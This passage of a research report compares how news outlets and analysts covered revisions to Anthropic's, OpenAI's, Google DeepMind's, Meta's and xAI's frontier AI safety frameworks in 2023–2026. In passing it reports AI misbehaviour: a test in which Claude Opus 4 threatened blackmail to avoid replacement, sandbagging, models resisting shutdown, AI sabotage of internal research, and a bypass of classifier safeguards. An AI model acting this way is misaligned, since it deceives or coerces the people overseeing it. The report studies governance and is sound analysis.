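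Two weeks later, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024), a set of recommendations by the LessWrong writer Akash, referred readers who didn't know the framework to Mowshowitz's critical essay for a summary.

### Six pages from Google DeepMind

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on May 17, 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit. The six-page framework defined seven "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It also listed levels of protection against theft and misuse, and DeepMind aimed to fully implement it by early 2025.

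In his same-day note, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Stein-Perlman suggested the document might not deserve to be called a responsible scaling policy, partly because it contained no commitments. He hoped DeepMind had rushed to publish before the summit and would soon share something stronger. The next day he published a fuller reading, titled *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*.

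Mowshowitz's *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) followed on June 18. It credits Stein-Perlman with observing that the word "commit" appears nowhere in the framework, and applies that observation to the testing schedule. DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, while Anthropic had promised to test at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every doubling. A company that waits longer between tests relies more on abilities growing smoothly in the interval. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for the strictest promise but doubted that the company would keep it, because outside estimates implied between four and eight rounds of testing from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

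Mowshowitz also found that DeepMind's framework listed levels of protection without a plan for matching them to particular dangers, and that it set no threshold for persuasion, although DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. A reader replied that persuasion was a lower priority than the other risks. In the same essay, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had still not defined its higher safety levels after nine months, and that OpenAI's framework did not bind Microsoft, which received all of OpenAI's models.

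His reading was not perfectly consistent. His summary has DeepMind "promise to halt" work if a model reaches a critical level before the protections are ready, which is hard to reconcile with a document that makes no commitments. Shorter summaries were even less clear on this point. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI governance documents, the framework "implements" security and deployment mitigations. DeepMind had only described levels of mitigation and said when it hoped to have the system in place. AGORA does label its summary as awaiting a second editor's review.

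### Anthropic's first rewrite

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, was the first revision of any of these frameworks, so no coverage could have scored a 4 on the depth scale before then. Anthropic set new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and replaced many specific safeguards with general standards. It called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

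In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman compared old and new clauses. Anthropic had doubled the interval for testing improvements made after training, from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Stein-Perlman accepted six months but objected to the word "routinely", which described how often staff would check whether a full assessment was due. He pointed out that if they checked after five and a half months and again two months later, they would miss the six-month limit. The ability to act autonomously, which had been enough to trigger ASL-3, became a "checkpoint" that prompted further work.

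Anthropic based its threshold for automated research on an estimate that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, from more computing power (4.2 times), better algorithms (2.8 times) and improvements after training (3 times). A model would cross the threshold if it helped produce two years of such growth in one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Stein-Perlman noted that research progress would have to more than double to reach the threshold if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Better algorithms and improvements after training would together have to supply a roughly 290-fold gain instead of the usual 8.4-fold, which means progressing about 2.7 times as fast.

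The most consequential change was to the exception for emergencies. In 2023, Anthropic had said it might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 replaced this with the clause about less careful competitors that was still in footnote 17 of version 2.2. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, which Anthropic did not mention when it said it was maintaining its commitment. Stein-Perlman printed both passages. He thought the idea behind the new one was fine, but wanted Anthropic to promise a much franker public warning if it ever used the exception.

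Stein-Perlman also wrongly accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its own thresholds in a report on Claude 3 Opus, and came close to calling the description a lie. An Anthropic employee disputed this, and another reader checked the definition in the policy, its appendix and the report. That reader largely sided with the employee but found the policy's wording confusing. Stein-Perlman apologised, withdrew the charge and left it visible in a footnote.

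### The analyses compared

| Framework | Analysis | Date | Approximate length | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | Habryka and Greenblatt | October 29, 2023 | 20-minute read | At least 2 |
| Preparedness Framework | Stein-Perlman | December 18, 2023 | 4-minute read | At least 2 |
| Preparedness Framework | Mowshowitz | December 21, 2023 | 21-minute read | 3 |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Stein-Perlman | May 18, 2024 | – | 3 |
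| Frontier Safety Framework | Mowshowitz | June 18, 2024 | 2,000 words | 3 |
| RSP 2.0 | Stein-Perlman | October 2024 | 2,000 words | 4 |

The table shows how little independent analysis a reporter could have consulted on the day a framework was released. Detailed arguments about Anthropic's first policy appeared only weeks later. Stein-Perlman welcomed OpenAI's within hours but heavily qualified that welcome the next day, so a reporter who quoted him that day would have missed the qualifications. The table has no rows for newspapers, wire services or technology desks, so it cannot show whether specialists read these four documents more closely than reporters did.

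## What did coverage of the 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI catch and miss?

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for the first time on April 15, 2025. Technology desks wrote about the new version within a day or so, and Zvi Mowshowitz published a long analysis soon afterwards, so readers can compare their accounts with the same text. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice that year, Meta published its first, and xAI issued a draft and later a final version.

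### What OpenAI changed

In 2023, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

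OpenAI now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It split the old model autonomy category, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving self-replication and long-range autonomy to the research group. Persuasion is in neither group.

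OpenAI also redefined the levels, making some harder to reach and at least one easier. In 2023, a model reached High for weapons if it helped people with basic training make one or enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Only the first now counts as High. A model that let anyone make a known weapon used to be Critical and would now be High. For cyberattacks, OpenAI lowered one of the thresholds for Critical. A model used to have to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help, but now it only has to do so in many hardened, critical systems.

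OpenAI also changed its testing rules. It had promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse, and to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 text no longer requires new tests when compute grows by a set amount. Testers must still use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but OpenAI mentions fine-tuning it only as an example of what to do before releasing a model's weights. Automated tests come first, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a slower "deep dive" by experts.

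A new section lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

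### Who reported which changes

The table compares four news articles with Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The articles are TechCrunch's *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), by Goldman and Kahn.

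| Change | TechCrunch | Goldman and Kahn | Axios | The Decoder | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and Medium removed | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Persuasion dropped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-replication moved to a weaker category | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons moved | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Definitions of High and Critical altered | No | No | No | No | Partly |
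| More automated testing | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer tests of fine-tuned models | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute trigger removed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Safeguards adjustable if a rival has weaker ones | Yes | Yes, without the conditions | No | Yes, with one condition | Yes |
| Score on the depth scale | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The desks mostly reported what OpenAI had told them. Every change that two or more of the news articles covered was also in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Finding most of the changes the desks missed required comparing the new framework with the 2023 text.

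The exception was the change to fine-tuning, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out on X. Goldman and Kahn reported his criticism on April 16, along with his remark that he was "overall happy" to see an update. A summary on the news site Briefly, *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, included his more specific complaint that OpenAI had left the change off its own list of changes. He was right about the list, since none of its twelve entries covers this change. His claim that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models was a little too broad, because letting customers fine-tune a model can still trigger new tests.

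A technology desk caught this omission, but Mowshowitz didn't mention it in his newsletter, although he warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list because it was incomplete. The circulating copies of his post are undated, but a listing on the aggregator Bored Reading suggests May 2025, some weeks after Fortune's article.

Transformer also gave the revision less attention than one might expect from a newsletter with specialist readers. Its late-April briefing, *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*, reported that OpenAI's head of Preparedness had left the post and that the company was consolidating governance under the Safety Advisory Group, but it did not mention the new framework. The newsletter had just returned from a break, which may fully explain the omission.

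### Self-replication

Axios opened its article by reporting that OpenAI was "adding new categories for models that could self-replicate or conceal their capabilities". Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was a new category, but self-replication had been in the framework since 2023. That version rated a model Critical if it could profitably survive and copy itself with minimal human instruction.

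Under OpenAI's new framework, self-replication has no threshold of its own. OpenAI promises to study it, work on ways to measure it, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Axios therefore presented self-replication's demotion as an addition. Goldman and Kahn likewise reported experts' praise for a stronger emphasis on autonomous replication.

OpenAI explains on the seventh page of the framework that replication used to be part of model autonomy. But in its list of changes, it says only that it is introducing research categories, including replication. Someone who read the list without the older document would reasonably, but mistakenly, think that the company had started covering more risks.

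OpenAI said it made the move because it didn't yet understand how such a model would cause severe harm well enough to track it formally. Mowshowitz disagreed strongly. He cited RepliBench, a new benchmark, as evidence that models were close to replicating by themselves, and objected to a method that guards only against dangers people can already describe in detail. He would at least have set provisional thresholds and, if no good measurement existed, had people judge whether a model had crossed them. For the same reason, he regretted that OpenAI had dropped the category of "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has identified yet.

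### Persuasion

Fortune's headline focused on persuasion, saying that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The word "critical" could mislead readers, because Critical is a risk level in the framework and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical for persuasion. Axios correctly reported that recent models had risen to Medium.

The article understated the importance of that detail. Under the 2023 framework, a High score would have required OpenAI to hold a model back until safeguards had reduced the risk. The framework's first worked example described how a High score for persuasion would delay a release. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, when its models were one level below High.

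An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable for OpenAI to deal with disinformation through its terms of service, since persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a chemical attack. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasive abilities and investigating influence operations, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune that OpenAI's decision ignored context, because persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

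Mowshowitz cited OpenAI's old definition of Critical persuasion risk, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and argued that society could not be expected to handle such a model. OpenAI now tracks only dangers that meet five criteria, and he concluded that persuasion failed the fifth, which requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to remedy anything.

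It's a good objection, but OpenAI based its explanation on a different rule. It said persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm, which a footnote sets at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A critic would then have to argue about how much damage a manipulated election or a mass fraud could do. None of the news articles discussed either rule in connection with persuasion. The Decoder listed all five criteria but didn't mention persuasion, the category OpenAI had dropped.

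### Rivals and "high risk" models

The provision on rivals was the most common angle. The TechCrunch article, Briefly's summary, a business news item headed *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), and Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* all led with it. A financial news report, *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead followed the company's framing and opened with a "more focused approach" and stronger requirements.

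TechCrunch covered the provision well. It printed the conditions in full from OpenAI's announcement, though the announcement refers only to a rival's "high-risk system", while the framework covers High and Critical. TechCrunch also contrasted OpenAI's assurances on testing with a Financial Times report that testers had less than a week to check a forthcoming model.

Goldman and Kahn noticed that the provision applied to Critical models, which suggests they had looked beyond the announcement. But they wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The provision also requires that the rival released its model without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI would still need safeguards, and the provision would change only how strong they must be.

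Fortune quoted the first sentence on the subject from OpenAI's announcement but left out the conditions that followed. It also quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who both warned of a race to the bottom. OpenAI had included one of the conditions, that it stay more protective than the rival, expressly to avoid such a race. The critics may still be right that this won't work, but Fortune's readers had no way to judge.

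Mowshowitz was milder than either of them. He could see why a company would want the exception, and he liked the requirement to admit using it, since OpenAI would in effect be accusing another company of recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name that company. He also saw a loophole in that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, so he suggested that a trusted third party decide. He thought a reckless competitor, especially one that was well behind, was a poor reason to take fewer precautions.

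Six months before OpenAI, Anthropic had adopted a comparable exception but did not mention it when announcing version 2.0 of its policy. OpenAI listed its exception in a bullet point and probably got more criticism for being open about it.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously refusing to release anything above "medium risk". This is only partly right, because OpenAI could already release a High model if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. Mowshowitz called the new rule "a rather large retreat" and, two paragraphs later, "not a functional change", which is closer to the framework's text.

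OpenAI did change how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023, it planned to rerun the same capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, using evidence such as the results of attack tests. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the proposed protections against misuse went in a sensible direction but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The decision now depends on the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group and, finally, OpenAI's leadership, rather than on the visible pass mark that the old rule had, at least on paper.

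### Clauses that no desk reported

OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so in all three tracked categories it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them. This is the closest the framework comes to a commitment to pause, and none of the four news articles mentioned it. Two of them, from TechCrunch and The Decoder, said that Critical systems require safeguards during development, which sounds like a much smaller promise.

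Mowshowitz did report the clause. He knew of no safeguards that would be adequate at the Critical level, and wanted OpenAI to say so if it knew of none either. He also argued that a halt has to come before a model reaches Critical. The clause became a practical concern in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

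The altered definitions got no news coverage, although they determine when any of the safeguards apply. Under the 2023 definition for self-improvement, for instance, a model was Critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, such as by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. It now has to be a superhuman research scientist, or to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

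OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation. Mowshowitz calculated that the company would go through about three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold, and probably four, because each new model would speed up the next. He thought that would be far too late to take precautions. He added that he had been told this second test was only a backstop, which leaves the superhuman scientist as the main test.

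He read the weapons definitions less closely. He wrote that OpenAI had strengthened them and that they now made more sense, but he didn't compare the old wording with the new. The new definitions are clearer, and they drop the distinction between "anyone with basic training" and "anyone" that he had criticised in 2023. But OpenAI achieved this by removing one way to reach High and one way to reach Critical. The definitions were about to matter, because two months later OpenAI warned that its future models would carry a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (2025).

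Mowshowitz also missed the end of the compute trigger, even though in 2024 he had praised OpenAI for promising more frequent tests than its competitors. OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside audits. In 2023, it said independent third parties would audit its evaluations on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 text provides for outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible". Mowshowitz pointed out how easily the company could decide against it, but did not mention the earlier promise. OpenAI also made its yearly safety drills a lower priority. It disclosed this in its list of changes, but none of these writers reported it.

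### Google, Meta and xAI

A dropped category made news more easily than an altered definition, and a missing document made news more easily still. A reporter can establish that a document is missing without reading a framework. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Briefly's summary also included this, and TechCrunch mentioned complaints about late reports.

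Google had the same problem that month. Transformer reported that the company had published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that the report contained almost nothing about safety. Transformer also quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford, who had told TechCrunch that outsiders could not verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. British lawmakers later raised the matter with the company.

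Reporters need to check even this kind of story against the text of the commitments. Transformer earlier suggested that Google was breaking its White House commitments. Readers pointed out that those commitments call for a report on every new release but don't say when it must appear. Transformer published the correction and added that the spirit of the promise was clear enough.

Google DeepMind's framework had more competition for attention. Its February 2025 revision came out around the time Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons. General readers can understand the loss of that pledge without a technical background, whereas the revision takes several paragraphs to explain. It is unclear how much coverage the revision lost as a result.

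Google's September revision had simpler subjects, manipulation and models that resist being shut down. Any desk could also have made the obvious comparison with OpenAI, which had removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google formally addressed manipulation. The two companies disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover much the same danger.

Meta published its framework in February 2025, and within weeks it had influenced OpenAI's, which credits it in a footnote with helping to inspire the five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Mowshowitz traced the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable to Meta's framework, where he had already attacked it. He conceded that it makes some sense, since a company can respond to a problem that develops slowly and can be fixed. The Decoder described the criteria without saying where they came from, and the other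 three news articles did not list them. When one company adopts another's narrow definition of risk, that may matter more than most single revisions, but it is hard to see in an article about one company.

xAI gave reporters a deadline, which it set for its final framework and then missed. Unlike Google's case, this one left no room for argument about whether there had been a date. The thresholds were a harder subject, and arguably a more important one. A story about the missed deadline would have been out of date once xAI published the final version, but the missing link between its thresholds and its release decisions was still there for the 2026 AI Safety Index to criticise.

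## Who noticed that Anthropic's commitments had changed in May 2025?

Two writers compared Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with earlier versions and found that Anthropic had dropped one promise and narrowed another. Both had published by the end of May 23, 2025. Anthropic had revised the policy on March 31 and May 14 and logged both revisions on its version-history page. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and TIME got the news of the safeguards from Anthropic. Reporters had covered OpenAI's April revision of its safety framework because OpenAI announced it.

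### What TIME reported

TIME published its article early, withdrew it, and restored it once Anthropic had announced the model. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the release as the policy's first real test. His main source, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan, told him about trials of a version of the model without the new safeguards. Anthropic had measured how much it helped novices trying to make a bioweapon, compared with Google or older models. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and Opus 4 did significantly better than both, though the article gives no figures for the difference.

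Kaplan said Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist, so the company preferred to apply the stricter standard, which it might relax after more testing. He did not claim that the model was definitely dangerous. Perrigo kept this distinction clear, though it would have been easy to omit in a short article.

Kaplan also explained how the safeguards work. Separate AI systems, called constitutional classifiers, scan users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic had tuned them to catch the long chains of specific questions that someone building a bioweapon might ask. Anthropic also bans users who persistently try to get around the safeguards, and it had paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a way to switch them all off at once, a flaw it then fixed. Kaplan conceded that the company was trying to block help only with the kinds of biological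 weapons that might cause something like a pandemic. In its own report on the safeguards, Anthropic likewise describes its protection as weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance or who take a route it did not study.

The article scores a 3 on the depth scale because Perrigo paraphrased the weapons threshold correctly. He was less exact about security, writing that Anthropic had protected the model against theft by non-state actors. The standard does not cover theft by about ten well-resourced non-state groups or, since May 14, by some of Anthropic's own employees. He also expected ASL-4 to apply to models that can do AI research without human input. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic requires only ASL-3 security for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and ASL-4 security for one that dramatically speeds up AI progress as a whole.

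Perrigo told readers plainly that the policy was voluntary, that Anthropic could change or abandon it at will, that the company judged its own compliance, and that breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except perhaps damage to the company's reputation. He also gave Anthropic's counterargument that a company earning over $2 billion a year from its models has good reason to finish its safeguards on time if it can't release a new model without them.

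Perrigo then wrote that Anthropic had so far kept to the policy. That was generous, since Anthropic itself had listed four ways in which it fell short of the full letter of the first version in October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. The larger problem is that keeping to a policy means less when the company can change it. Perrigo treated changes to the policy as something that might happen under commercial pressure, and his article mentions neither of the revisions Anthropic had made in the previous eight weeks. He had interviewed Kaplan earlier in May, while Anthropic was finalising the safeguards.

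### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic was releasing a model under ASL-3 safeguards and that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4. In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in that version because it expected any definition of the higher levels to go out of date.

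Whether that was correct depends on what "define ASL-4" meant, and Anthropic had worded the promise in three ways. One was the sentence that Obsolete quoted. In a list of commitments, Anthropic promised that ASL-4 *evaluations* would come before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In a table, it promised both "capabilities and warning sign evaluations" by the same point, meaning a description of the dangerous abilities, and tests that would show a model getting close to them. A footnote adds that an ASL is primarily a set of safety measures, which suggests that defining ASL-4 would include setting out its safeguards.

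| What "define ASL-4" could cover | What version 2.2 contained |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, expected to require ASL-4 safeguards |
| Warning-sign evaluations | No specific tests, only a duty to check that a model is far enough below the higher thresholds |
| Safeguards | A brief statement that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by state-level attackers, with more to come in "a future update" |

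A model reaches the CBRN-4 threshold if it can help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. Anthropic added this threshold in the March 2025 revision, in which it also dropped the promise, so it delivered part of what it had promised and withdrew the rest.

When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels work. This is partly right, since in that revision Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models, kept it for safeguards, and stopped relying on tests specified in advance. But Anthropic did not announce its decision not to maintain the promise until the changelog for March 31, 2025, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into levels,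 so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity.

After publication, Anthropic contacted Obsolete again to say that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this to the article and replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the warning-sign evaluations. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the first policy as a form of pause, called the claim false. He said Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, before release and published the details in the system card. At least one forum user who had repeated Obsolete's charge then withdrew it and apologised.

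Hubinger was right about CBRN-4 but wrong about AI R&D-4, which calls for ASL-3 security. He presumably meant AI R&D-5. Perrigo made a similar mistake, which is easy to make because CBRN-4 goes with ASL-4 but AI R&D-4 does not. Hubinger's point about testing is stronger. If Anthropic ran evaluations for the higher thresholds, those evaluations existed by the time of the release, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic had defined them before training the model, as it had promised to do in 2023.

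A reader of Obsolete's article asked whether Anthropic had technically reached ASL-3, since it had applied the safeguards as a precaution. The 2023 wording mostly rules out that defence, because it set the deadline at the point when a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which could happen well before anyone confirmed that the model was dangerous.

The redline Obsolete acknowledged in its correction must be the one for version 2.2, because version 2.1, which dropped the promise, has no redline. It presumably includes the explanation, because each version's changelog repeats the earlier entries. Readers could find the explanation without the redline, because it had been at the back of the policy since March 31.

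Most of Obsolete's charge is right, in a narrower form. Anthropic did drop a promise shortly before it would have applied, and it still hadn't specified the ASL-4 safeguards. But it broke no rule in force at the time, and Obsolete's statement that the policy did not define ASL-4 was too broad. The headline's word "quietly" is a fair description of the summary on the web page but less fair to the changelog, where the company explained its decision plainly.

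The spokesperson had also cited the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in approving changes as evidence of a proper process. Obsolete noted that TIME had reported a year earlier that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article came out.

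### The footnote about insiders

The May 14 revision changed the footnote on insiders, so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer covered theft by anyone who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights".

The earliest detailed criticism appears to have come nine days later from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two writers who had debated the original policy on LessWrong in 2023. He posted it as a thread on X and later copied it to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) welcomed the new safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements".

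Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. The CBRN-3 threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and the company thought this more likely through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For automated research, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its internal work, which doesn't require theft.

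Greenblatt had some sympathy with the argument about weapons, but he thought a thief might take the model for its commercial value and it could then spread widely. He rejected the argument about research because a model that can replace entry-level researchers could greatly speed up the work of a less careful company or a hostile state that stole it. The ASL-3 standard also has to last until a model reaches the next threshold. By his rough estimate, Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI made research about five times as fast.

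He made his most useful point about organised cybercriminals, against whom Anthropic still promised to be highly protected. Such groups typically break in by hacking an employee's account and using that person's access. If the exclusion covers many technical staff, it is hard to see how the company could resist these criminals without also guarding against misuse of its employees' access. A later LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, applied similar reasoning to corporate espionage teams, which the standard also covers, and argued that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

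Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had breached the old rule. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as the company can't rule out that a model needs it, and he saw no reason for Anthropic to lower a standard it already met. But he also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up, or a late security review might have found a weakness that Anthropic covered with such measures until the rule changed. It might also have reached its decision about the model after May 14, though that would have left only eight days before the release. Nothing public settles which of these happened, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke its policy.

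He didn't think a temporary dip in security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He appreciated that Anthropic explained its changes, and he noted that other companies had worse security commitments and mostly worse safety policies.

Obsolete's author commented under his own article that the security change was "a more significant walkback" than the one he had reported. That seems right, because the footnote changed a requirement for the model Anthropic released the following week, while the ASL-4 promise was about preparing for later models.

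### Interviews and old versions

Neither Obsolete nor Greenblatt needed an interview to find these changes, because Anthropic had published all the relevant text. Both score a 4 on the depth scale. Kaplan told TIME how Opus 4 had performed in the trials with novices, which neither could have learned from those documents. Interviews would also have helped answer the remaining questions about the footnote, such as how many employees it excluded and why Anthropic changed it that month. TIME was well placed to ask them, but would have needed to notice the footnote first.

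Comparing versions did not guarantee accuracy either. Obsolete overlooked the ASL-4 thresholds until Anthropic got in touch, and the article improved as a result.

Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* repeated Kaplan's remarks from TIME, but gave more prominence to a test in which Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. It wrongly presented the ASL-3 safeguards as Anthropic's response to the blackmail, when the company had adopted them because of the risk from weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* correctly linked the safeguards to weapons and added that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 remained under ASL-2.

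It is unclear whether any general news outlet reported the dropped promise or the narrower security standard at the time.

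## How was Anthropic's 2026 rewrite reported?

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. TIME reported in an exclusive that the company was dropping the policy's central pledge to hold back models it couldn't make safe. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with penalties if it kept restricting how the US military could use its Claude models, so many reporters had to cover two Anthropic stories at once. Over the next six weeks, newsletters and a research institute examined the nineteen-page policy.

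### What Anthropic changed

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research. The policy therefore has one list of safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

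The lists cover four thresholds. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons closely follows the old CBRN-3. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or something at least as strong, for models that reach it. The higher weapons threshold applies to models that could help groups such as expert-backed teams with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to the industry list, this would probably call for Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's own list doesn't include Security Level 4.

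The new sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, such as those used inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic plans to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in regular reports. The last threshold, for automated research, replaces two older ones. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic calls such a model "highly capable", and several of its other promises apply only to models at that level. Anthropic removed nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without explanation.

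Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause, but an appendix contains two narrower ones. Under one of them, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long pause would give competitors time to catch up, so the delay could end while the danger remained.

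The other promise to delay applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its own safety. Anthropic will then wait until it matches them. Under a third clause, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily wait.

Version 3.0 also requires two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, and it will grade its own progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger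 from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only when it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. In its announcement, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots.

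### How the main change reached the news

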